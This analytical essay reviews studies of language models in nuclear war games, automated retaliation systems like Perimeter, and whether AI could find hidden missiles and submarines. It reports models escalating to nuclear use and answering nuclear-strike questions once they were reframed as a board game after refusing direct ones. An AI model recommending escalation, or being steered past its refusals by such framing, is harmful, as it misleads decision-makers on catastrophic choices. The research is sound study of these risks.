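In most of these studies, researchers give the model a written description of a crisis and tell it which country or leader it represents. The model chooses from a fixed list of actions, usually ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and the researchers score each action by how escalatory it is. They repeat the exercise because a language model can give a different answer each time. A few studies also give the same crisis to people.

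*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for later work. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 Chat. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations, which had different histories and aims. On each of 14 simulated days, the nations chose from 27 actions, and a language model then described the consequences. The researchers scored actions from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They used three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each simulation 10 times.

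All five models escalated at first, and none reduced its level of escalation over the two weeks. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The jumps in escalation were sudden and followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers reward the answers that people rate highly.

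*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a two-move US-China war game that had no nuclear options. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the others they differed systematically, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or only to give the team's decision. The models also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and personal preferences, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use one to simulate a particular foreign leader.

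### Payne's 21 games

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used newer models and a longer crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 329 turns in total.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a value from −95 to 1,000, with the first nuclear strike on a military target at 450, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions.

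In every game, at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that it was considering using nuclear weapons, and both sides did so in 95 per cent of games. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Nuclear threat against cities | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
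| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The column for tactical use may include games in which a model only made threats, because Payne defines tactical use as any action valued at 450 or more, and two of the options above 450 are threats.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which made up 6.9 per cent of actions. After 268 nuclear threats and strikes, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

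GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with deadlines. Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, at which the side with more territory won unless one side had already won outright. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of its eight games with a deadline. The median of its highest escalation step per game was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 (between a threat against cities and a final warning) with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then, as time ran out, chose several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

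Payne concludes that developers should test a model under different time limits, because a model that seems restrained without a deadline may not be restrained with one. The advice is sensible, but his experiment does not isolate the effect of the deadline, as he acknowledges. The scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines. In one, the model was told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, it was reminded of the nuclear taboo and then told that all options must be considered. All three all-out nuclear wars happened in these two scenarios. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

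### What the rules rewarded

The game's rules often made escalation a good strategy. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat against cities counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both launched all-out attacks in the same turn. A side that launched alone could therefore win, whereas a real attacker would have to expect retaliation from the victim's submarines.

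The models behaved very differently under the same rules, so the rules do not fully explain their behaviour. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities.

Another problem is that accidents could only escalate the conflict. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* (2026), a post on an online forum, points out this problem and counts 46 accidents. They caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both listed under GPT-5.2 in the table. Gemini deliberately chose the third.

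The sample is also small. Claude never reached all-out war in its 14 games, and Payne treats this as a ceiling that the model had learned. But a model with a 10 per cent chance of reaching all-out war in each game would still have a 23 per cent chance of avoiding it in all 14.

News reports simplified the results further. At least one nuclear strike occurred in 95 per cent of games, but the headline of Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) suggests that nearly every decision was for nuclear use. An average game had about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 9 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 95 per cent of games that long would contain at least one. The forum post similarly notes that, in Payne's data, even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or anything above it in at most 11 per cent of its actions.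 The share of games matters more for judging the consequences, since a single strike would be a catastrophe, but the rate per choice is better for comparison with studies that ask a model one question at a time.

### The largest test

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the company Scale AI, put single questions to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country that the model advised and, in the escalation scenarios, added sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered each version five times.

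The escalation menu had five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Random choice would select one of the two nuclear options 40 per cent of the time. The models selected one in between 8 per cent of answers, for Baidu's ERNIE, and 23 per cent, for GLM, from another Chinese developer. Nearly all of these answers were nuclear threats. Claude never chose nuclear use. Gemini chose it most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but also chose no escalation more often than any other model.

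Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64 per cent of Payne's games, but recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers in the benchmark. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of games and the second a share of individual choices. The rest probably comes from the rules, the rival and the many turns over which a crisis could build up, so neither figure describes the model's behaviour in general.

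If these models are to be used as advisers, their inconsistency may matter more than how often they chose nuclear options. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42 per cent of prompts, and those prompts accounted for 78 per cent of its nuclear answers. An officer who asked it once would not know that asking again might bring the opposite advice. Greater consistency did not necessarily mean greater restraint, since Gemini was both the most consistent model on escalation and the one that most often chose nuclear use.

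The share of nuclear options also depended heavily on which country the model advised, averaging 31 per cent across models for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some threaten early use. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike had less effect, increasing the share of nuclear options by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models.

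The fixed list of options kept the models from giving some responses they would otherwise have proposed. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Most of the alternatives they proposed, across all topics, combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

### Would a model advise a real staff in the same way?

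The wording of a question can change a model's answer considerably, and a staff officer would word it differently than a simulation does. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused when asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine models tested answered when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. Only one side in the game had nuclear weapons, and launching them was always the best move, so a launch there is weak evidence of how a model would treat a rival that could retaliate. Some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

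Users can also steer a model towards restraint. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Adding an instruction of under 50 words to consider ways to de-escalate cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. The fall to zero is weak evidence because the ten original runs included only about six nuclear actions, but the drop in the overall score was statistically significant.

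Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that earlier studies measured models in a default state that a careful user would change. But it is unclear whether the advice improved, because the experiment did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, and a lower escalation score can also mean failing to respond to a real threat. If fifty words can make a model more cautious, a user could also word a prompt to make it escalate more readily.

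Training data may explain some of the models' escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, observe that the classics of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private meetings that are not in the training data. Fiction could have a similar effect, since crises that end quietly make less exciting stories. This explanation is plausible but hard to test while developers keep their training data secret.

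A model also has nothing to lose. Tong Zhao, a scholar at Princeton quoted by Common Dreams, suggested that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. Human players in a war game don't face real destruction either, but they have some idea of what it would mean. Payne adds that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

These studies therefore cannot show how often a model in a command staff would recommend a nuclear strike. Their evidence that models are inconsistent applies better to that setting. A model that changes its answer when someone repeats a multiple-choice question is unlikely to be dependable when the question is longer and the facts are disputed. As Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but armed forces already use such models to inform human strategists'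 discussions.

### The case for using models to study escalation

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, argues that planners should use language models to estimate how an adversary would respond to an attack. Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, opposes giving AI any authority over nuclear use or military plans. He worries that planners in a war with China would have to guess which American attacks might provoke a nuclear response. They could give a model profiles of China's leaders, its aims and the state of its forces, and use it to estimate how China would react if conventional weapons destroyed a naval base on Hainan island. In his invented example, the model gives a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20 per cent of no response, 10 per cent of a nuclear strike on Guam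 and 2 per cent of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this estimate as one input among several.

Peters writes that if AI can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. That condition is hard to test. Checking a forecaster's 10 per cent estimates requires many cases in which it gave that figure, to see whether the event happened in about a tenth of them. There has never been a nuclear response to a conventional attack, so nobody can say whether 10 per cent is a better estimate than 1 or 30. Precise numbers could also give a commander more confidence than the evidence justifies, especially if a second run of the model produced different ones.

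Human planners also have no record of nuclear wars to learn from, but they still have to make the estimate. Peters's case is easier to defend if it claims only that a model could help them by suggesting a response they had overlooked, whether or not its percentages were right.

Panda and Reddie would also use language models to support people. They think models could write scenarios, prepare answers to players' questions, help a team think through the enemy's options and search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns. They regard games played only by models as a category error, because war games exist to study human judgement and a model's moves are evidence about the model. Payne is more ambitious and hopes that models could play thousands of games to explore how crises develop, provided researchers first establish where the models' reasoning matches people's and where it differs.

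### What a useful test would measure

The most obvious gap in the recent work is the lack of human answers to the same questions. Jensen and colleagues had none, and recommend collecting them. Experts disagree sharply about nuclear crises, so a fair comparison would need a large and varied group of them, and would test whether a model's answers fall within their range. It should also measure how often the experts change their answers when asked again, since 43 per cent agreement is hard to judge without the human figure.

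Researchers could test Peters's claim about prediction on conventional crises. They would ask a model how governments will respond to events that happened after its training ended, then compare its forecasts with the outcomes, expert forecasts and a simple rule, such as assuming that a government will do what it did last time. If a model failed this test, there would be no reason to trust its predictions of nuclear decisions. Passing would be encouraging, though leaders may behave differently once nuclear use is possible.

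The most relevant experiment would study people using a model, because automation bias could lead a staff to accept bad advice. Researchers could randomly assign teams of officers to handle the same crisis with or without a model, and plant errors in some of its answers. They could record how many errors the officers caught, which options they considered and what they recommended. A model that seemed moderate but left out an important option could do more harm than one that favoured nuclear threats, if the team rejected those threats.

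Any such test should use the complete system a staff would have, including its instructions, documents and software tools, because these can change a model's behaviour. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they tested, so an armed force would have to repeat its tests whenever the developer updated the model.

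## Would automated retaliation strengthen deterrence?

Decades before language models, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a much simpler system designed to retaliate even if an American first strike had killed the country's leaders. Such a system can make retaliation more certain. How much this adds depends on what the threat is for. Most rivals already believe a threat meant to deter a nuclear attack on a state's own territory, but they have good reason to doubt one meant to coerce them, such as a warning not to help a neighbour the state has invaded.

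### Perimeter

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, worked. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, the leaders were presumed dead, and the system transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

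On this account, the leaders decided whether to switch the system on, and the official in the bunker decided whether to launch. Other accounts give people a smaller role. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) cites David Hoffman's book on the subject, which describes the system as becoming "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership gave the order. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* treats Perimeter as a case of a major power accepting automatic nuclear use. All these accounts are second-hand descriptions of a secret system, and they don't establish how much discretion the official had.

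Perimeter's current status is also uncertain. Schwartz and Horowitz write that it may still be active in some form. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s, said in an interview cited by Lowther and McGiffin that it had been improved and was working. He was well placed to know, but Russia benefits if its rivals believe this, whether or not it is true.

The reported design limited the risk of an accident. Soviet leaders meant to activate Perimeter only if they feared losing control of their forces, and sensors are less likely to falsely detect a nuclear explosion than to mistake sunlight for a missile. The system might also have made launch on warning less tempting, because leaders who expect retaliation to follow their deaths can wait to see whether the warheads arrive.

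### The proposal for an American system

Lowther and McGiffin, who both taught in US Air Force nuclear education programmes, published their article in August 2019. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons would soon leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They quoted a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Slower cruise missiles can fly low and take indirect routes to avoid radar. Lowther and McGiffin worried that an enemy would first use such weapons against the American command system.

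They wrote that the United States might therefore need an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". The president would decide in advance how to respond to different kinds of attack. The AI would detect an attack, select the matching pre-approved response and direct the forces to carry it out. Unlike Perimeter, the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat, so it could respond before any warhead had exploded.

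The article is more tentative than its title. It also considers three other options: building mobile missiles and other forces that could survive a surprise attack, striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent, and placing American missiles close enough to rivals to give them equally little warning, in the hope that they would negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin conceded that AI was "no panacea" and that a program cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as it can with the board game Go. They said their main concern was the shrinking decision time, whichever solution the country chose.

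Their argument combines two problems, speed and stealth. Faster decisions could help when sensors detect a fast missile, but an AI that relies on those sensors can't respond to a stealthy missile they miss. Making the AI more sensitive would cause more false alarms, and in this system a false alarm could launch missiles.

### Objections to an American dead hand

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, replied within a month that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". The simplest objection is that American submarines can already retaliate after the silos have been destroyed, so a president does not have to decide in six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin listed the deaths of many Americans among the harms of absorbing a first strike, but an automatic counterstrike would not save those people from warheads already in flight.

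Submarines still need an order to launch, and an attack might kill everyone entitled to give it. A government can prepare for this by delegating launch authority to other people. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of their paper, notes that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did so in various circumstances. An officer with this authority might launch without good reason, but can also notice that a report makes no sense.

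A mistake by an automated retaliation system would be much harder to undo than most computer errors. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value within minutes. The market recovered, but a missile launched in error cannot be recalled. The Soviet Union's experience with VRYAN, a program that estimated the risk of an American first strike, was also discouraging. Officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the resulting bias contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

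Designers could let a person cancel the launch, but that person would have to doubt the machine when it was wrong. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they trusted it anyway, and later told the researchers there had been other evidence, though there had been none.

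The owner's risk also accumulates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of launching by mistake. If the risk is the same every day and each day is independent, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in *n* days is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*

This comes to about 0.3 per cent over 30 days, 3.6 per cent over a year and 31 per cent over ten years. A state that switches its system on only in a crisis might accept the 30-day risk, although the daily risk would probably be higher then. A system designed to respond to a surprise attack would have to stay on all the time.

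If a rival responded by building a similar system with the same error rate, the chance that at least one system would launch by mistake within a year would rise to about 7 per cent. The other system would then detect a real attack and retaliate as designed, so one error could start a nuclear war that neither government had chosen.

### How automation makes a threat believable

The case for using automation in coercion builds on the work of Thomas Schelling, an American theorist of nuclear strategy. He compared a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then knows that they will crash unless he swerves.

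A threat to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that handing the decision to a computer makes the threat more credible. A computer does not take the consequences of a nuclear war into account unless it is programmed to.

A simple condition expresses this reasoning. If *p* is the chance, as the target sees it, that the threat will be carried out, *L* is the loss the target would suffer and *C* is the cost of yielding, the target yields if:

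*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a target state would lose 1,000 units if its rival launched and 50 if it yielded. It will yield if it puts the chance of a launch above 5 per cent. If it thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance that the rival's leader would launch, it will resist. Now suppose it sees a 1 in 10 chance that the rival has switched on an automated system that is 90 per cent certain to launch. The overall chance rises to about 11 per cent, and the target yields even though the rival has not proved that the system exists.

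Automation would add little to the deterrence of a nuclear attack if the attacker already expects retaliation. If the attacker sees a 95 per cent chance of retaliation, even a perfectly reliable automated system could raise it by only five percentage points. The gain could be much larger for a state whose leaders and communications might not survive a first strike. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that situation.

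The condition also assumes that the target will be safe if it yields. If *a* is the chance that the system will launch anyway, by mistake, the target has reason to yield only if:

(*p* − *a*) × *L* > *C*

An automated system that seems likely to fire whatever the target does is frightening, but it gives the target little reason to comply. A coercer therefore needs a system that others believe will reliably launch if they cross a red line, and only then.

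### Experiments with the British public and Parliament

No state is known to have used an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version people control the launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

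They surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023 and about 1,060 in February 2024. In the first survey, they told respondents outright that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. They left this out of the second, which made its two versions more alike and the test harder. In October 2024 they gave the second wording to 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Each MP saw both versions in random order, whereas members of the public saw only one.

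| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 percentage points | Significantly higher | About 39% in both versions; no significant difference |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower; strong opposition to crossing it rose from 10.9% to 20% | Lower, but not significantly | Support for crossing it fell by about 9 points |
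| Perceived chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon by mistake | Up more than 13 points | Significantly higher | 26.3% without automation and 28.2% with it; no significant difference |

The public found automated threats more credible in both surveys but was significantly more willing to back down only in the first. MPs were more willing to back down but did not find the threats more credible. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz's August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, therefore oversimplifies the results when it says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down.

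The commitment logic, which works by raising the perceived chance of a launch, does not easily explain the result for MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. Chance is also a possible explanation, since the experiment included only 117 MPs and measured three outcomes. The effect was statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.02) but amounted to only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale.

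In the first survey, automation increased the perceived risk of accidental nuclear use about equally whether NATO held back or crossed the line, so under the revised condition it gave respondents little extra reason to yield. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could encourage a target to back down. That makes sense if backing down would persuade Russia to switch the system off, but respondents were not told that it would. They may simply have reacted to a more frightening situation.

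Automation also mattered less to MPs than whether the threat was explicit. The 2025 version of the paper includes a milder scenario in which Putin warned NATO but did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat under human control moved MPs 0.39 points towards backing down, about twice as far as automation moved them beyond that. A government that wanted to frighten Parliament could achieve much of the effect by making an explicit threat, without giving up control of its weapons.

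In the scenario, British and American intelligence agencies also confirmed that the automated system was on. Convincing rivals of this would be a major obstacle for a real coercer, which probably would not let them inspect the software. The respondents all came from one country and were not ministers receiving secret advice in a crisis. In the first survey, between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing Putin's line. The experiments provide some evidence that automation could help a state coerce others, but they did not test whether it would deter a nuclear attack.

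### Who would be tempted?

Russia and the United States have different reasons to consider automation. Horowitz had already linked risky automation to fear of decapitation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, which he wrote with Schwartz, adds two possible motives: fear of rapid defeat in a conventional war, and conventional weakness. These motives fit Russia better than the United States because Russia faces stronger NATO conventional forces. Russia has also not publicly pledged to maintain human control, as the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states have.

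Rivals can influence these motives, because a government that does not expect a decapitating strike has less need for a dead hand. Lowther and McGiffin write that after the United States learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly.

Political leaders may also be unwilling to give up control. AI Frontiers argues that proposing to let AI make nuclear decisions would end a democratic politician's career, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to hand over important decisions. Perimeter is consistent with this reluctance because it took over only when the leaders seemed to be dead. A ruler who would never share power while alive might accept such a system, but to use automation for coercion, he would have to give up control while still alive and able to negotiate. Perimeter is therefore a good precedent for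 automated retaliation by a state that fears decapitation, but a weak one for the threat in the British experiments.

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, defends human fallibility in *Salvific User Error* (2026), published in the journal *Survival*. According to a summary by the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, he accepts that the main advantage of a dead hand is certainty, since it would strike even if part of the command system failed. But he argues that deterrence also needs time, communication and the chance to reconsider, all of which depend on people. Officers who departed from procedure have helped to prevent disaster, so doubt, fear and caution are not necessarily defects in a decision-maker. Orlando would use AI to analyse data and intelligence but not to decide on a launch, partly because it performs badly in unfamiliar situations.

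He wants states to discuss a ban on AI launch decisions, but thinks nobody could be certain of compliance. In his view, this uncertainty would strengthen deterrence, because an attacker might fear automatic retaliation by a machine without conscience or hesitation. He compares this to the "madman theory", the idea that a leader gains leverage by seeming irrational enough to carry out a terrible threat.

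If Orlando is right, a state can gain some of the deterrent benefit without building the system, because the attacker only has to suspect that it exists. The commitment calculation supports this, since a 1 in 10 suspicion changed the target's decision. But suspicion would add little deterrence against an attacker that already expects retaliation. In a crisis, it could also make a rival more afraid of an accidental launch and quicker to put its own forces on alert.

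## Could AI expose the forces needed for retaliation?

A state whose missiles or submarines will survive a first strike has little need for a dead hand, and its leader can wait when a warning is doubtful. Silos cannot move, and missiles have become accurate enough to threaten them. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a December 2023 symposium paper, the political scientist Daryl Press puts the chance that two American warheads would destroy a Russian silo at about 79 per cent in 1985 and 96 per cent today. Mobile launchers and submarines are safer because an attacker does not know where they are. If a leader believes that AI can find them, waiting looks dangerous. NC3 then has to deliver warnings sooner, and the launch order has to go out before the enemy's warheads arrive.

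### What an attacker has to do

A counterforce strike is an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces. To destroy a hidden weapon, the attacker has to complete a chain of steps, and then one more to learn whether the weapon was destroyed.

| Step | Mobile missile launcher | Missile submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pick out a vehicle in a large area | Pick out a faint sound or echo from the noise of the sea |
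| Classify | Tell the launcher from a lorry or a decoy | Tell the submarine from a ship, a whale or a decoy |
| Track | Keep contact while it drives, parks or enters a tunnel | Keep contact for days or weeks |
| Pass the location | Get the position to a weapon before the launcher moves on | Report from under water without alerting the submarine |
| Strike | Land a warhead close enough | Get a weapon within range before the submarine escapes |
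| Confirm | Check that the wreck was a launcher | Check that the submarine has sunk |

AI can help most with the first three steps, by searching large amounts of sensor data and combining reports from different sensors. It cannot remove cloud cover or shorten a missile's flight. Small failure rates also compound across the chain. If each of the five steps up to the strike independently succeeds 98 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys about 90 per cent of its targets. Destroying 99 per cent requires each step to succeed 99.8 per cent of the time.

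### Finding missiles on land

Satellite cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these conditions hold over land about 30 per cent of the time. Using weather records for 2021, they calculate that a satellite could have photographed two American submarine bases and two bomber bases at the same time for only 64 hours that year. They conclude that even continuous optical imagery should not seriously threaten a large country's deterrent.

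Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes gathered along the satellite's path into a detailed image. Another mode detects moving vehicles by the slight frequency shift in their echoes. This is hard to do from orbit because the satellite's own speed causes a far larger shift, and a launcher can avoid this kind of detection by stopping.

Radar coverage has been expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 radar satellites would cost $66–95 billion to build and run for 20 years, yet could image a given area at one-metre resolution only 20–40 per cent of the time. Raising this to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for each extra satellite in the 2007 study. But Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each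 small satellite surveys only about a hundredth of the area, so most of the saving disappears when cost is measured by area covered. They still think that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

In *Hide and Seek*, his 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald simulated the whole task of tracking and attacking mobile launchers, from the satellites' orbits to the planning of the attack. He found that tracking the launchers would take 50 or more radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat the system. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, had reached a similar conclusion about a proposed American radar system and China's DF-31 missile. But Li did not think the DF-31 was safe, because the United States had so many warheads to use against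 it.

Some countermeasures target the classification step, where an attacker would rely most on AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Even with the sharpest satellite images, an attacker could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. Fetter and Sankaran add that generative AI could produce fake radio traffic for decoy transmitters, and that a state could afford hundreds of these for each real one. A state can also save its best deceptions for wartime, so the attacker's software would first encounter them during an actual attack.

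An attacker that has found a mobile launcher must still hit it, and the launcher may move before the missile arrives. A ballistic missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to reach its target. In 30 minutes, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres if it can leave the road. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that destroying a launcher confined to one road would take up to a dozen nuclear warheads, and one with a choice of routes at least several dozen. At the higher rate, destroying 100 launchers would take thousands of warheads. The attacker could instead send new coordinates to the missile in flight, but the United States has avoided this for its nuclear missiles because an enemy might jam the signal or divert the warhead.

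Recent wars show that a determined attacker can find and strike missiles and bombers at shorter range. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that Operation Rising Lion, Israel's 2025 campaign against Iranian missile forces, and Ukraine's attacks on Russian bombers are warnings for China. Israel combined intelligence, covert operations and conventional forces, and greatly reduced Iran's ability to fire back. But a conventional campaign can succeed by destroying part of a missile force over several days, while a nuclear first strike has to destroy nearly all of it before the owner can respond.

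### Finding submarines

Light and radar do not travel far through sea water, so submarine hunters mostly rely on sound. With passive sonar, they listen for machinery and propellers. Stefanick (2025) writes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that submarines have become so quiet that passive detection ranges seem to be shrinking, despite better sonar and signal processing. The 2009 collision between a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic may illustrate how hard they are to detect. Active sonar, which sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, can find a silent hull. But the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can detect the echo, which gives it a chance to leave.

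Machine learning might pick out weaker signals, but it faces the same trade-off between missed detections and false alarms as early warning does. A search over a large area involves thousands or millions of decisions every hour about whether a sound is a submarine. With a million decisions an hour and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the hunters would have to investigate 100 false contacts an hour. If they made the software less sensitive, they would miss the quietest submarines. The ocean also distorts sound unpredictably, which limits what any algorithm can recover. Training data are probably scarce too, since navies seldom get good recordings of a rival's newest submarines.

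American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. An underwater drone that travelled at 10 kilometres an hour and could detect any submarine within 10 kilometres would sweep 4,800 square kilometres a day. Covering 10 million square kilometres in a day would take about 2,100 of these drones, and a moving submarine could still enter an area they had already searched.

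Some writers expect radar satellites to find submarines by detecting the waves that submarines make on the surface. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves. Magnetic sensors work only at close range.

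Russian and Chinese submarines are more vulnerable than American ones because they are easier for American attack submarines to detect and their ports are close to US allies. Both countries therefore keep many of their submarines in "bastions", home waters that they can defend with aircraft, ships and mines. The Strategist's *China's deep difficulty* (2025), an Australian commentary, argues that no other country comes close to the United States in submarine warfare and rejects claims that China is about to catch up.

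Stefanick nevertheless expects all three countries' missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. New sensors and underwater drones are easier to install and maintain near home than off a distant enemy's coast, so he thinks they will help the defender of a bastion more than the intruder. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with, down from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. His argument is convincing for a long war of attrition, but less so for a crisis that begins with American submarines already following their targets.

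### The case for growing vulnerability

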